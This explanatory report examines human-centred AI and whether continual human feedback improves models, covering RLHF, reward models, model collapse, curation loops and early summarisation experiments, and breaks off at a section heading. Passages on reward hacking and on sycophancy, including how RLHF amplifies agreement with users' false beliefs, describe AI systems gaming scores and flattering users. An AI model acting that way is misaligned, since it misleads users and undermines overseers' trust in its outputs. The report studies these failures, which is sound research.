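# Human-centred artificial intelligence: does continual human feedback improve AI systems?

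## What human-centred AI means and how a feedback loop works

Human-centred artificial intelligence (AI) is AI designed around people's needs and kept under human control. The idea comes from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, and universities and companies have adopted the name. Some of them use it in a narrower sense, for AI that keeps improving because people judge, correct or react to what it does. This narrower sense includes the claim that continual human input makes a system better, which experiments can test and this report examines.

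### Two meanings of the term

For decades engineers described automation on a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 version has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) instead treated automation and human control as separate dimensions and argued that good design can achieve a high level of both.

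One of Shneiderman's examples is a phone camera. It sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, but the user previews the picture, decides when to take it and can touch the spot that should be sharp. Shneiderman accepted that some cases call for automation without human control. An airbag has to fire before anyone could approve it, and aircraft interlocks stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air. But he blamed excessive automation for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a flight-control system depended on a single sensor and the pilots had no training in how to override it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, still treats the separation of control from automation as Shneiderman's key insight.

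The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, which opened in 2019, uses the term in much the same way. Its glossary entry, *What is Human-Centered AI?*, defines it as an approach that puts human needs, values and well-being first, and its mission statement, in *About*, calls for AI "designed to augment rather than replace people". Shneiderman's slogan, in *Human-Centered AI* (Issues in Science and Technology), is that AI should "amplify, rather than erode, human agency". None of these definitions requires a system to change after its release.

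The second meaning does require it. The glossary entry *Human-centered artificial intelligence*, from the consulting firm Cognizant, defines the term as systems that are "continuously improving because of human input". A system can meet this definition and fail the first one. For example, a video feed that adjusts to every click could get steadily better at keeping people watching, yet give viewers very little control because they can neither see nor change what steers it. Cognizant's list of business benefits includes "addictively rewarding user experiences", with Instagram and games as the examples.

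An AI system can also be human-centred without a feedback loop. Stanford HAI's *Humans in the Loop* (2019), an essay by the music technologist Ge Wang, describes a student's proposal for a tool that rewrites legal documents in plain language, with a slider for the amount of jargon. The slider gives readers control, but the tool does not need to learn from their settings. Wang's other main example, the researcher Rebecca Fiebrink's program Wekinator, meets both definitions. It lets musicians train a digital instrument by showing it examples of gestures and the sounds they should produce, and they can keep adding examples until it responds as they wish.

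The related term "human in the loop" covers both meanings. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies it to systems in which people give guidance, correct errors or make the final decision. A loan officer who signs off every automated decision is in the loop by this definition, even if the model never changes.

### The claim about bias and bad data

Advocates of human input often go beyond claiming that it improves AI systems, and say that people repair the bias and bad data that automatic training leaves in place. *The Future of AI Needs a Human Touch*, from Appen, a company that sells human-annotated training data, warns that algorithms can amplify bias through feedback loops. It recommends keeping people in a "continuous feedback loop with the model" to watch for bias and correct errors. The page thus treats feedback loops as harmful or helpful depending on whether people are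 in them. Because Appen earns its money from the input it recommends, the page shows that the claim is in circulation but is no evidence that it is true.

Wang argues that a system combining human and machine can do no worse than full automation, because the person can always defer to the machine. He supports this with a tool by his former student Nick Bryan, which separates the instruments in a recording. The user marks on a picture of the sound roughly where an instrument is audible, listens to the result and marks again. Wang reports that the tool outperformed its fully automated rivals. His argument holds only if people know when to defer, since a person who overrules a correct output makes the result worse. It also concerns one person working on one task. When feedback retrains a shared system, it also changes what the system does for people who gave no feedback and have no chance to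 overrule the change.

### The stages of the loop

A feedback loop is a repeated cycle of releasing a system, collecting feedback, deciding which feedback to trust, updating the system and testing it before the next release. Gmail's spam filter is an everyday example.

The loop begins with release, when people first see the system's outputs. Gmail's filter sorts incoming mail into the inbox or the spam folder, and users see the result. Developers often pay labellers to compare a new language model's answers before the public sees them.

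*Collecting feedback.* Gmail users can report a message as spam or mark one in the spam folder as "Not spam". Chatbot users can usually rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and are sometimes asked to choose the better of two answers. Paid judgements take more organising. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks are spent largely on calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

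A system that learns from feedback has to decide which feedback to trust, because a single spam report could be a mistake or a grudge against a newsletter. In a blog post for Gmail users, Google (2007) explained that it records which senders each person has flagged and lets that record override the general filter for that person. For everybody else, it combines the reports and starts blocking similar mail once many people have flagged the same message.

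Conversations with chatbots need more sifting, because most of what users type is not feedback. The method in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) has a language model read the user's replies and extract only suggestions that bear on the original question, ignoring small talk and new questions. Praise without a specific suggestion can produce no entries, so this kind of record leans towards complaints. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) adds a check in which a model judges whether simulated user feedback contains advice that would help anyone or only expresses one person's taste, so an automatic system helps determine which human feedback counts.

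*Updating* the system may mean making a small change, such as adding a rule that blocks a sender, or retraining the whole model. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* takes an approach between these two, turning the extracted suggestions into short written instructions that a model follows when it revises its answer.

*Testing.* A developer needs to check whether the update helps before releasing it to everyone. Google has tracked the share of good mail that Gmail users report as "Not spam" as a measure of how often the filter is wrong. This measure misses good messages that sit unopened in the spam folder. For chatbots, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* uses a language model to check whether a revised reply resolves the issue the user raised. A reply can pass that check and still be wrong if the user was wrong to complain. Companies with many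 users can also run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the results.

When developers release the updated system, it operates under new conditions. Spammers, for example, reword their messages once the filter catches them, so last month's reports become less useful. People also now react to the updated system's outputs, so each round of feedback depends partly on earlier rounds.

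### Kinds of feedback

Feedback is explicit when a person deliberately gives a verdict, and implicit when the developer infers one from what the person does. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts the feedback in 141 papers along nine dimensions. Five kinds of feedback matter most for understanding the evidence on feedback loops.

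A rating scores a single output, such as with one to five stars or a thumbs up or down. It takes a second to give, but people use the scale differently, so one person might give four stars to an output that another would give three.

In a comparison, labellers judge which of two or more outputs is better, so they don't have to agree on what a score of four means. They often also mark how strongly they prefer the winner, on a scale of five or eight points. Lambert notes that developers commonly record only which output won and discard the strength of the preference. Comparisons are the standard kind of feedback for language models, although Metz and colleagues consider them a very limited way for people to express what they want.

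Corrections provide more information because the person changes the output into what it should have been. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) represents a correction mathematically as the difference between what the system did and the corrected version. Its framework also includes demonstrations, in which a person performs the task from scratch. Demonstrations are useful for training, but the person is not responding to anything the system produced.

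Written comments explain what is wrong. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), labellers take about three times as long to write a comment as to make a comparison, but they provide much more detail. However, training needs numbers, and developers have no simple way to convert written criticism into them.

Behaviour is the easiest kind of feedback to collect and the hardest to interpret. A user who rephrases a question was probably unhappy with the first answer, but one who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, and Lambert lists it among the companies that train their models on which one people choose. Users give the company a comparison just by picking a picture. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also describes a method that takes its critiques from people's brain signals.

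*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* describes all these kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the set contains two outputs. In a demonstration, it contains everything the person could have done. This description assumes that people tend to choose what they value most, which can be false when they are tired, are too polite, or don't know the right answer.

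### Reward models and RLHF

Language models start out as base models, which developers train only to predict text. Lambert gives an example using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version names George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of web text about state governors, plant breeders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which received further training, partly on human preferences, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

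The best-known method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard version, the developer first trains the base model to answer questions, using examples of questions with good answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers. The developer uses their choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human raters in this last step because no workforce could read that many answers.

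Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose that A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 per cent.

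To train the reward model, the developer adjusts it until its scores make the choices people made probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. In the example, the error is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, to which the model gave a probability of only 27 per cent. Training changes the scores more when the error is larger.

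The formula depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73 per cent, so a high score does not mean that an answer is good in absolute terms. Lambert notes a related limit in the data, which show only that the chosen answer was better than the alternatives, when every answer in the comparison may be wrong. The formula also does not distinguish hesitation from disagreement. It gives 73 per cent if every labeller leans mildly towards A, and also if 73 labellers in a hundred firmly want A while the other 27 firmly want B. This matters for social bias because the 27 may largely belong to one group.

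A reward model only approximates human preferences, and training a language model hard enough against it leads to reward hacking, where answers score well without having the qualities the score was meant to measure. Lambert reports a test of this by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic in 2022. They split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then used one reward model to train the language model and the other only to check the results. After about 150,000 training samples, the language model's gains in score on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second.

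The usual defence is a penalty, subtracted from each answer's score, that grows as the new model drifts from the starting model. Developers measure this drift, called KL divergence, by comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to text the new model has written. The penalty is large when the new model often writes things that the starting model would almost never have written. Without some such restraint, training can produce a model that repeats phrases, suddenly switches language or writes nonsense.

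Developers have to judge how strong to make the penalty. A weak penalty leaves room for reward hacking, while a strong one limits how much the feedback can change the model. Because the penalty measures only the distance from the starting model, it pulls the model back towards that model's biases and errors as well as its fluency.

### Purely data-driven training

The natural comparison is with purely data-driven training, in which a system learns from collected data and no person judges its outputs. A base model is the clearest example. Training on mathematics problems also counts when a program checks the answers. Writers on design sometimes use "data-driven" differently. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review of Shneiderman's work in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts human-centred thinking with a "data-driven approach" that focuses mainly on the speed and accuracy of algorithms.

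The two kinds of training overlap. People wrote most of the text that base models learn from, and that text is full of their opinions and corrections of one another. A click on a search result is behaviour that a company can log like any other data, but it is also a reaction to what the system showed. Google says that Gmail users vote "with their clicks", although someone who clicks "Report spam" may only want to get rid of the message.

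AI feedback, in which another model judges the output, makes it even harder to separate systems that use human feedback from those that do not. No person looks at the output, but the judging model learned its standards from human writing and often from human preferences. According to Lambert, human data was the only workable source of feedback when the first RLHF models appeared, and models have since taken over much of the work because they are far cheaper. An experiment on human feedback therefore usually compares more human judgement of outputs with less, and rarely tests a system without any human influence. The result depends heavily on what replaces the human judgement.

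### Four faults that feedback might repair

"Biased data" is a loose term for several problems that need different remedies. Fei-Fei Li, the founding director of the Stanford institute, gave examples in Stanford Magazine's *New Institute Prompts Focus on People Friendly AI*: racially biased AI in parole hearings and lending, face recognition that failed on people with dark skin, and medicines tested on men but prescribed to women.

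Social bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or describes groups of people. It can come from accurate data. If a bank turned down too many applicants from one group, its records of those decisions may be correct, but a model that learns from them will reproduce the pattern. Checking the records for mistakes or adding more of them does not help. A human judge can help by objecting to the pattern, but only if they notice it and do not share the prejudice.

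A label error is a wrong answer that someone has recorded as correct, such as an ordinary message labelled "spam". Human review is better suited to this fault than to others, because a second person can look at the same item and disagree, although they can also be mistaken.

Re-checking existing data cannot fill gaps in its coverage, such as a shortage of faces with dark skin in a collection of photographs. Feedback can reveal such a gap when the people it affects use the system and report its failures, but people who gave up on the system early or never had access to it send no reports.

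Data that was once accurate can become outdated. Google Flu Trends, a project that began in 2008, estimated the spread of influenza from what people typed into the search engine. It worked for a while, but its predictions failed after people's search habits changed and Google revised the search engine, and Google closed the project. Shneiderman cites it as a case of machine learning that repeats the past. Fresh data is the obvious remedy, and it need not involve human judgement, since a new season of medical records would have shown that the predictions were off. Continual feedback still has an advantage over a single round of labelling, because it keeps arriving as the world changes.

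Feedback is also data, and it can have any of these faults. Lambert lists several common biases in preference data that pass easily into the finished model. Labellers favour long answers and certain kinds of formatting, and the opening words of an answer can sway them more than the rest. They also reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which became notorious in April 2025 after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Developers can detect a preference for length and correct for it in training fairly easily. Lambert says sycophancy is harder to remove because it starts with the people giving the feedback and usually falls outside the instructions that labellers receive.

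## What mathematics predicts when people repeatedly select a model's outputs

A slight preference among labellers, say for longer answers, has little effect in one round of training. But in a feedback loop, a model's outputs help to train the next model, so the preference acts again in every round. Researchers have worked out the long-term effects of such loops by treating a model as a list of probabilities, one for each possible output, and calculating how they change from round to round. The calculations greatly simplify real training, but they separate the effect of people's choices from the effect of simply retraining on generated data, whereas experiments tend to mix the two.

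### Retraining without selection

A model that trains on its own outputs, with nobody selecting among them, tends to lose variety. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare outputs disappear first. Later, the outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less.

When models train on earlier models' outputs, rare types of output disappear mainly by chance. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's outputs are of some rare type, and the next model trains on 100 samples. The samples have a 37 per cent chance of including none of that type. If they include none, a model that copies its training data exactly will never produce that type again. Over enough rounds only one type survives, and each type's chance of being the survivor equals its share of the original data. Real models also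 introduce errors, because they cannot represent the data perfectly and their training does not find the best fit.

Shumailov and colleagues used Meta's small language model OPT-125m to continue passages from Wikipedia, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, later models became worse at predicting real text. Given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When they kept a random tenth of the original text in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

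Developers rarely throw away their old data, however. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse no longer occurs if generated data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied the case where each round also adds some fresh real data that nobody can tell apart from the generated data, as when a developer collects text from the web. They proved that with any fixed share of fresh real data, however small, the model eventually approaches the true distribution. The share can even shrink towards zero, as long as it does so slowly.

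The error can take a very long time to shrink. If less than half of each new batch is generated, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data, so doubling the number of samples halves the squared error in the estimated average. Above one half, it falls much more slowly. To halve the squared error, the number of samples must grow 32-fold with 90 per cent generated data, and about 10<sup>15</sup>-fold with 99 per cent. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, many of the loops that Turgeman and Tirer proved safe would count as collapsed for any practical length of time.

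Their proof assumes that the data follow a bell curve and that the model only has to estimate its centre and spread, which is far simpler than learning language. They also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Image quality improved from the starting point whenever the new data included real photographs, but when the share of generated images was high, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

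People could help such a loop by identifying the real data. In the bell-curve model, with a million samples and 90 to 95 per cent of each batch generated, discarding all the generated data would help about as much as a thousandfold increase in useful data. But most human feedback records which outputs people like, whether or not those outputs resemble the real data.

### How selection reweights a model

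Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering to future work. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analysed it in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), using Midjourney as their example. When Midjourney users pick one of four pictures to enlarge, the picture they choose can end up in JourneyDB, a public dataset that other developers can train on.

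In this analysis, the model generates K candidates and a person picks one. Each candidate x has a reward r(x), which represents how much people like it. The probability that the person picks x is exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K candidates. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The next model trains on the picks and learns to reproduce them in the same proportions.

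When K is very large, the candidates mirror the model's full range of outputs, and the rule becomes simple. Each round multiplies the probability of every output by exp(r) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. After t rounds, starting from probabilities p₀, this gives

p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x))

where ∝ means "proportional to". RLHF has a similar solution. If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, then the ideal result of RLHF is

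p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

After t rounds of picking and retraining, the model is identical to one trained by RLHF with a penalty weight of β = 1/t. Ten rounds are equivalent to a weight of 0.1, and a hundred rounds to 0.01. Developers who use RLHF set this weight deliberately, but in repeated selection the equivalent weight falls with each round, even if no one involved knows that they are training a model on preferences.

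The process is slower with few candidates because a person can only choose from the outputs shown. With K candidates, an output's probability can grow by at most a factor of K in one round, so it can at most double when there are two.

### Why reward rises and diversity falls

Average reward rises because each round gives more weight to outputs that people like. Let w stand for exp(r). With many candidates, one round changes the average of w as follows:

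new average = old average + variance of w / old average

The variance measures how much w differs between outputs. The average goes up if people like some outputs more than others, because the variance is then positive, and stays the same if they like them all equally.

The same equation implies that the variance shrinks to zero. The average can't rise above the value of the best-liked output. If the variance stayed above some positive level, however small, the average would rise by at least a fixed amount each round and eventually pass that limit. As the variance approaches zero, nearly all the remaining outputs come to have nearly the same reward.

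Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model ends up producing only the best-liked of its original outputs. Those outputs keep their relative proportions, so variety remains among equally liked ones, but anything people like even slightly less disappears. In this idealised setting, selection can remove a model's faults but cannot fill gaps in its data, because it cannot create anything that the first model had no chance of producing.

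A mild preference builds up quickly. For example, suppose a model produces equal numbers of two types of output, A and B, and raters favour A by a reward gap of 0.2. In a direct comparison, they would pick A about 55% of the time.

| Rounds | Share of A, two candidates | Share of A, many candidates | Share of A, many candidates, half of each round's data fresh and balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
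| 1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 73% | 88% | 55% |
| 20 | 88% | 98% | 55% |

Without fresh data, B almost vanishes, even though raters prefer it in 45 per cent of direct comparisons. Fresh data prevents this by pulling the model back towards an even split in each round. The pull grows as A's share moves away from 50 per cent, and it balances the effect of selection when A's share reaches about 55 per cent. If only a tenth of each round's data is fresh, the two balance when A's share is about 79 per cent.

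Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that, for mixtures of this kind, reward stays above its starting level and the model stays within a fixed distance of the original data. The second guarantee holds only if people's picks make up less than 1/K of each round's data, which is a quarter for Midjourney's four pictures. The example shows that a loop can also settle above that limit, but the theorem then no longer limits how far the model might drift.

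### A quality difference or a shared prejudice

The meaning of the 0.2 gap depends on what A and B are. Suppose first that A is a correct explanation and B contains a common mistake. Raters notice the mistake only some of the time, so they favour A only slightly, but repeated selection still produces a model that is right 98 per cent of the time. This is the best case for human feedback, because the process achieves much more than any single rater could.

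Now suppose the request is for a picture of a doctor, A shows a man, B shows a woman, and the original data were evenly split. Raters pick the man slightly more often because he looks more like their idea of a doctor. After 20 rounds, 98 per cent of the doctors are men. Training on the balanced data alone would have kept the split at 50 per cent, so human feedback has created a social bias that the data did not contain.

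The numbers are the same in both cases because the formula includes only the size of the gap, not the reason for it. Fresh data also has the same effect in both cases. It keeps women among the doctors, but if B is the mistaken explanation, it also keeps the mistake in 45 per cent of answers. It protects against prejudice only if it is itself balanced. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs information from outside the loop, such as a check of the facts or a decision about what a fair set of pictures would contain.

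A preference can also cause bias without being about any group. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, producing 50,000 images per round and keeping 2,500. Their selection rule favoured images that a separate classifier was confident about, regardless of class. The sizes of the ten classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A human preference for polished English could likewise favour some groups' writing without anyone intending it. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal in size and the average reward still rose before levelling off. A program selected the images in these runs, so they test the mathematics but provide no evidence of how people choose.

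### Assumptions about raters and training

The analysis by Ferbach and colleagues assumes that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly. Real models learn from limited samples, so they also lose some types of output at random, as in ordinary model collapse, and a minority type that raters dislike can disappear sooner than the formula predicts. Models also generalise, so they sometimes produce outputs that no one selected in earlier rounds. Developers add new material, test each version and discard bad ones. A loop that runs for 20 rounds without intervention, using only its own selected outputs, is therefore a limiting case.

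The assumption that everyone shares one reward function matters even more. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) allows raters to differ from one another and to choose inconsistently. In this model, average reward still improves from round to round, and the loop stabilizes if it includes enough reference data.

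How much diversity survives depends on how raters disagree. Suppose the 55 per cent for A comes from firm tastes, so that 55 raters in a hundred always pick A if they can and 45 always pick B. With two candidates, B still dies out, because raters who want B often see two As. With four candidates, those raters can usually find a B, and A settles at about 59 per cent of outputs. So showing more candidates speeds up the collapse if all raters lean mildly the same way, but protects the minority if raters hold opposing views.

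*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes using disagreement deliberately, by alternating between two conflicting reward functions during retraining. In the example with many candidates, a round that favours A by 0.2 followed by one that favours B by 0.2 brings the split back to exactly 50 per cent. The two rounds cancel only if the preferences are equally strong. If one group prefers A by 0.3 and the other prefers B by 0.1, A still takes over, at half the original speed. The method also requires someone to decide which groups take turns.

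### Why agreement with the user can grow

Sycophancy is a case where raters' preferences conflict with accuracy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied requests in which the user expresses a false belief, such as "I think the answer is X" when X is wrong. They asked when RLHF makes a model endorse such beliefs, rather than correct them, more often than before.

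Their starting point is the RLHF solution above. Let s be the strength of training, which is 1/β, and let A equal 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects the mistake. For a given request, the share of agreeing answers then changes by

covariance of A and exp(s · r) / average of exp(s · r)

with both quantities calculated over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(s · r) than correcting ones. Sycophancy grows exactly when this is so on average over the requests.

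When training is weak, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. If a model agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than a correction, training with strength 1 raises agreement to 41 per cent, and strength 4 raises it to 76 per cent. A model that almost never agrees to begin with changes little under weak training, because it produces few agreeing answers to reinforce.

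Strong training can have a different effect because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores. A few answers that agree with the user and have exceptional scores can then increase sycophancy, even if answers that correct the user score better on average. A developer who compares only average scores would miss this.

The gap in reward comes only from people's comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by converting the agreeing answer's share of the votes in each pair into log-odds, the logarithm of the votes for divided by the votes against, and taking the average. If the reward model can match the raters' choices exactly, the mean reward favours agreement whenever this average is positive. The agreeing answer can win most pairs and still have a negative average. If it wins 55 per cent of the votes in nine pairs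 but only 5 per cent in a tenth, the average is slightly negative because the large loss in the tenth pair outweighs the narrow wins in the others.

Raters who reward agreement with every user teach a model to tell people on opposite sides of a debate that they are right, so balancing the political views in the training data would not remove this bias. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the request judges the answer, since people who hold a false belief will tend to prefer answers that confirm it. Chatbot users who click the rating buttons are judging answers to their own requests, whereas paid labellers can judge answers to requests that other people wrote.

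### A penalty for agreement

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The right size for a given request is

(1/s) · ln(average of exp(s · r) for agreeing answers / average of exp(s · r) for correcting answers)

or zero if this number is negative. In the example it equals 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and returns the model to 30 per cent. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty gives the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. It therefore disturbs the other effects of training as little as possible. But it only stops the increase, and the 30 per cent of agreeing answers that the model gave before training remain.

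To apply the penalty, a developer has to know which requests contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. That is hard when a user only hints at an opinion, and a model in training may learn to agree in ways that go undetected. Calculating a separate penalty for every request would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single average value. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy, but did not train a model with their own version.

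To test the condition directly, they took a set of factual questions and added a user's wrong belief to each. They generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correct ones per question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. So a typical reward model favours agreement on only some questions, and stronger training with it can make a model more sycophantic on those questions and more honest on others.

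The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of preferences, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models also make errors unrelated to the raters' bias, which allow reward hacking. In the test, the researchers instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting answers, which may differ from what it would have said without that instruction.

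### Models that learn from each other

In the analyses so far, each model learned only from its own outputs. In practice, developers train models on web text and pictures, some of which were made by other companies' models, and often use one language model to write training data for another. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analysed two models that learn partly from each other. They proved that both models stabilise if each round includes enough real data. They then examined how a model's alignment, meaning the average reward its own users would give it, changes when its developer adds more curated data.

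More curation improves alignment when users directly curate a single model's outputs, but it can reduce alignment when two models train on each other's outputs. One reason is that some of a model's curated data come from the other model, whose users may want something else. Alignment can also fall even when the added data move a model in the right direction. The change in that model alters the other, whose outputs then alter the first, and this indirect effect can be larger than the direct one and opposite to it.

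Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes captions and a model that makes images, each described by two numbers. Users of the caption model care only about its first number. Extra curation directly raises that number by 1 and lowers the second by 1. But once the effects on the image model, and its effects back on the caption model, are included, the balance point for the first number falls by 0.5. A weakness of the example is that, with the values they chose, a full cycle through both models multiplies some deviations from the balance point by about 1.6, so repeated retraining would move the models away from that point.

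Their experiment on CIFAR-10 is better evidence because the models did settle. They trained two image generators on equal amounts of real and curated data, with one curated for warm colours and the other for cool ones. They then gave the warm-coloured model 2,000 extra curated images per round, raising the curated share from 50 to 60 per cent. This made its images warmer when no more than 30 per cent of its generated data came from the other model, but less warm in a setting where that share was larger. The extra images also reduced the share of real data to 40 per cent, so the effect may not be due to curation alone.

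A second experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, showed that testing a model only on its own task can miss this influence. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, and trained each entirely on data from the other. Each model's scores hardly changed on its own task but improved on the other model's kind of text.

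The proofs assume that training always has a single best solution and that small changes in a model cause only small changes in its data. These assumptions are hard to verify for large neural networks. The image experiment used simple, directly conflicting formulas as preferences, and some of the resulting images were almost a single colour. Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments as stress tests. The experiments show that more curation does not always help, but they do not measure how often it backfires in real products.

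### Preferences that move with the model

All these results assume that people's preferences are fixed. But people may come to like what they see often, and experiments have found that writing with an opinionated AI assistant shifts users' opinions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the model of Ferbach and colleagues so that, after each round, people's preferences move a little towards the average of the generative model's current outputs.

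Without reference data (a fixed set of outside examples), any type of output can end up as the only one. If a type starts with a large enough lead, both in the model's outputs and in people's preferences, selection makes it more common, people come to like it more, and it takes over. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". Lock-in weakens the usual argument that high ratings show a system has improved, since ratings may rise partly because people have grown used to the system.

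With enough reference data, the loop always settles in the same place, wherever it starts. The proof requires reference data to make up more than five-sixths of each round, even if people's preferences are extremely weak. At the strength of preference that Wei and colleagues used in their experiments, fewer than one sample in ten billion could be one that people selected. These are worst-case limits, and much less reference data was enough in practice. When 90 per cent of the training images came from the balanced CIFAR-10 collection, the ten classes stayed close to equal for all 20 rounds.

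When the model trained only on selected images and the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes went from about 10 per cent of its output to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. Users who initially preferred cats produced a model that drew mostly cats. These runs are limited evidence about the effect of changing preferences, because preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's outputs in each round. About four-fifths of the original preference would have remained after 20 rounds whatever the model produced, and fixed preferences of that strength would also have made airplanes dominate the output.

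Wei and colleagues also worked out how to choose reference data that protect particular classes at low cost. They required each of four classes to keep at least 8 per cent of the output. When an even mix of reference images made up half of the training data, the four classes' shares were only 5.9 to 7.7 per cent after 20 rounds. A mix weighted towards the protected classes kept all four above 8 per cent while making up only a third of the data, though the total cost was slightly higher. Like the agreement penalty, this method requires someone to decide first what to protect.

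The model of how preferences change is a guess. It describes the whole population with one set of preferences and assumes that the more people see something, the more they like it. If people instead tire of familiar outputs, their choices will favour rarer ones, and repeated selection could help preserve diversity.

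## Controlled experiments: human feedback against more data, larger models and automatic feedback

The mathematical results treat people's preferences as a known formula, so only experiments can show whether real judgements improve real models more than the alternatives do. Instead of paying for human judgements, a developer could train on more data, build a larger model, or use a program or another model to do the judging.

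### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI ran an early test of RLHF on a task that people can judge quickly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked hired labellers which of two short summaries of a Reddit post was better. They trained a reward model on about 65,000 of these comparisons, then used the reward model to train language models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The researchers gave the labellers detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

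The baseline models learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They were trained without human judgements of their outputs, so they count as purely data-driven. Labellers preferred the small feedback-trained model's summaries to the users' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a data-driven model ten times larger.

Part of this advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters. Even after a correction for length, labellers preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the users' own about 65 per cent of the time. Without any training on news, this model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size that had learned from news summaries.

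The study lacks an important baseline because Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have labellers write an equivalent amount of high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. Reddit users write their summaries casually, whereas the comparisons took thousands of hours of supervised labour. The experiment therefore shows that training on careful human judgements worked better than training on casual human writing, but it does not show that labellers' time is better spent judging summaries than writing them.

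### InstructGPT against larger models and more data

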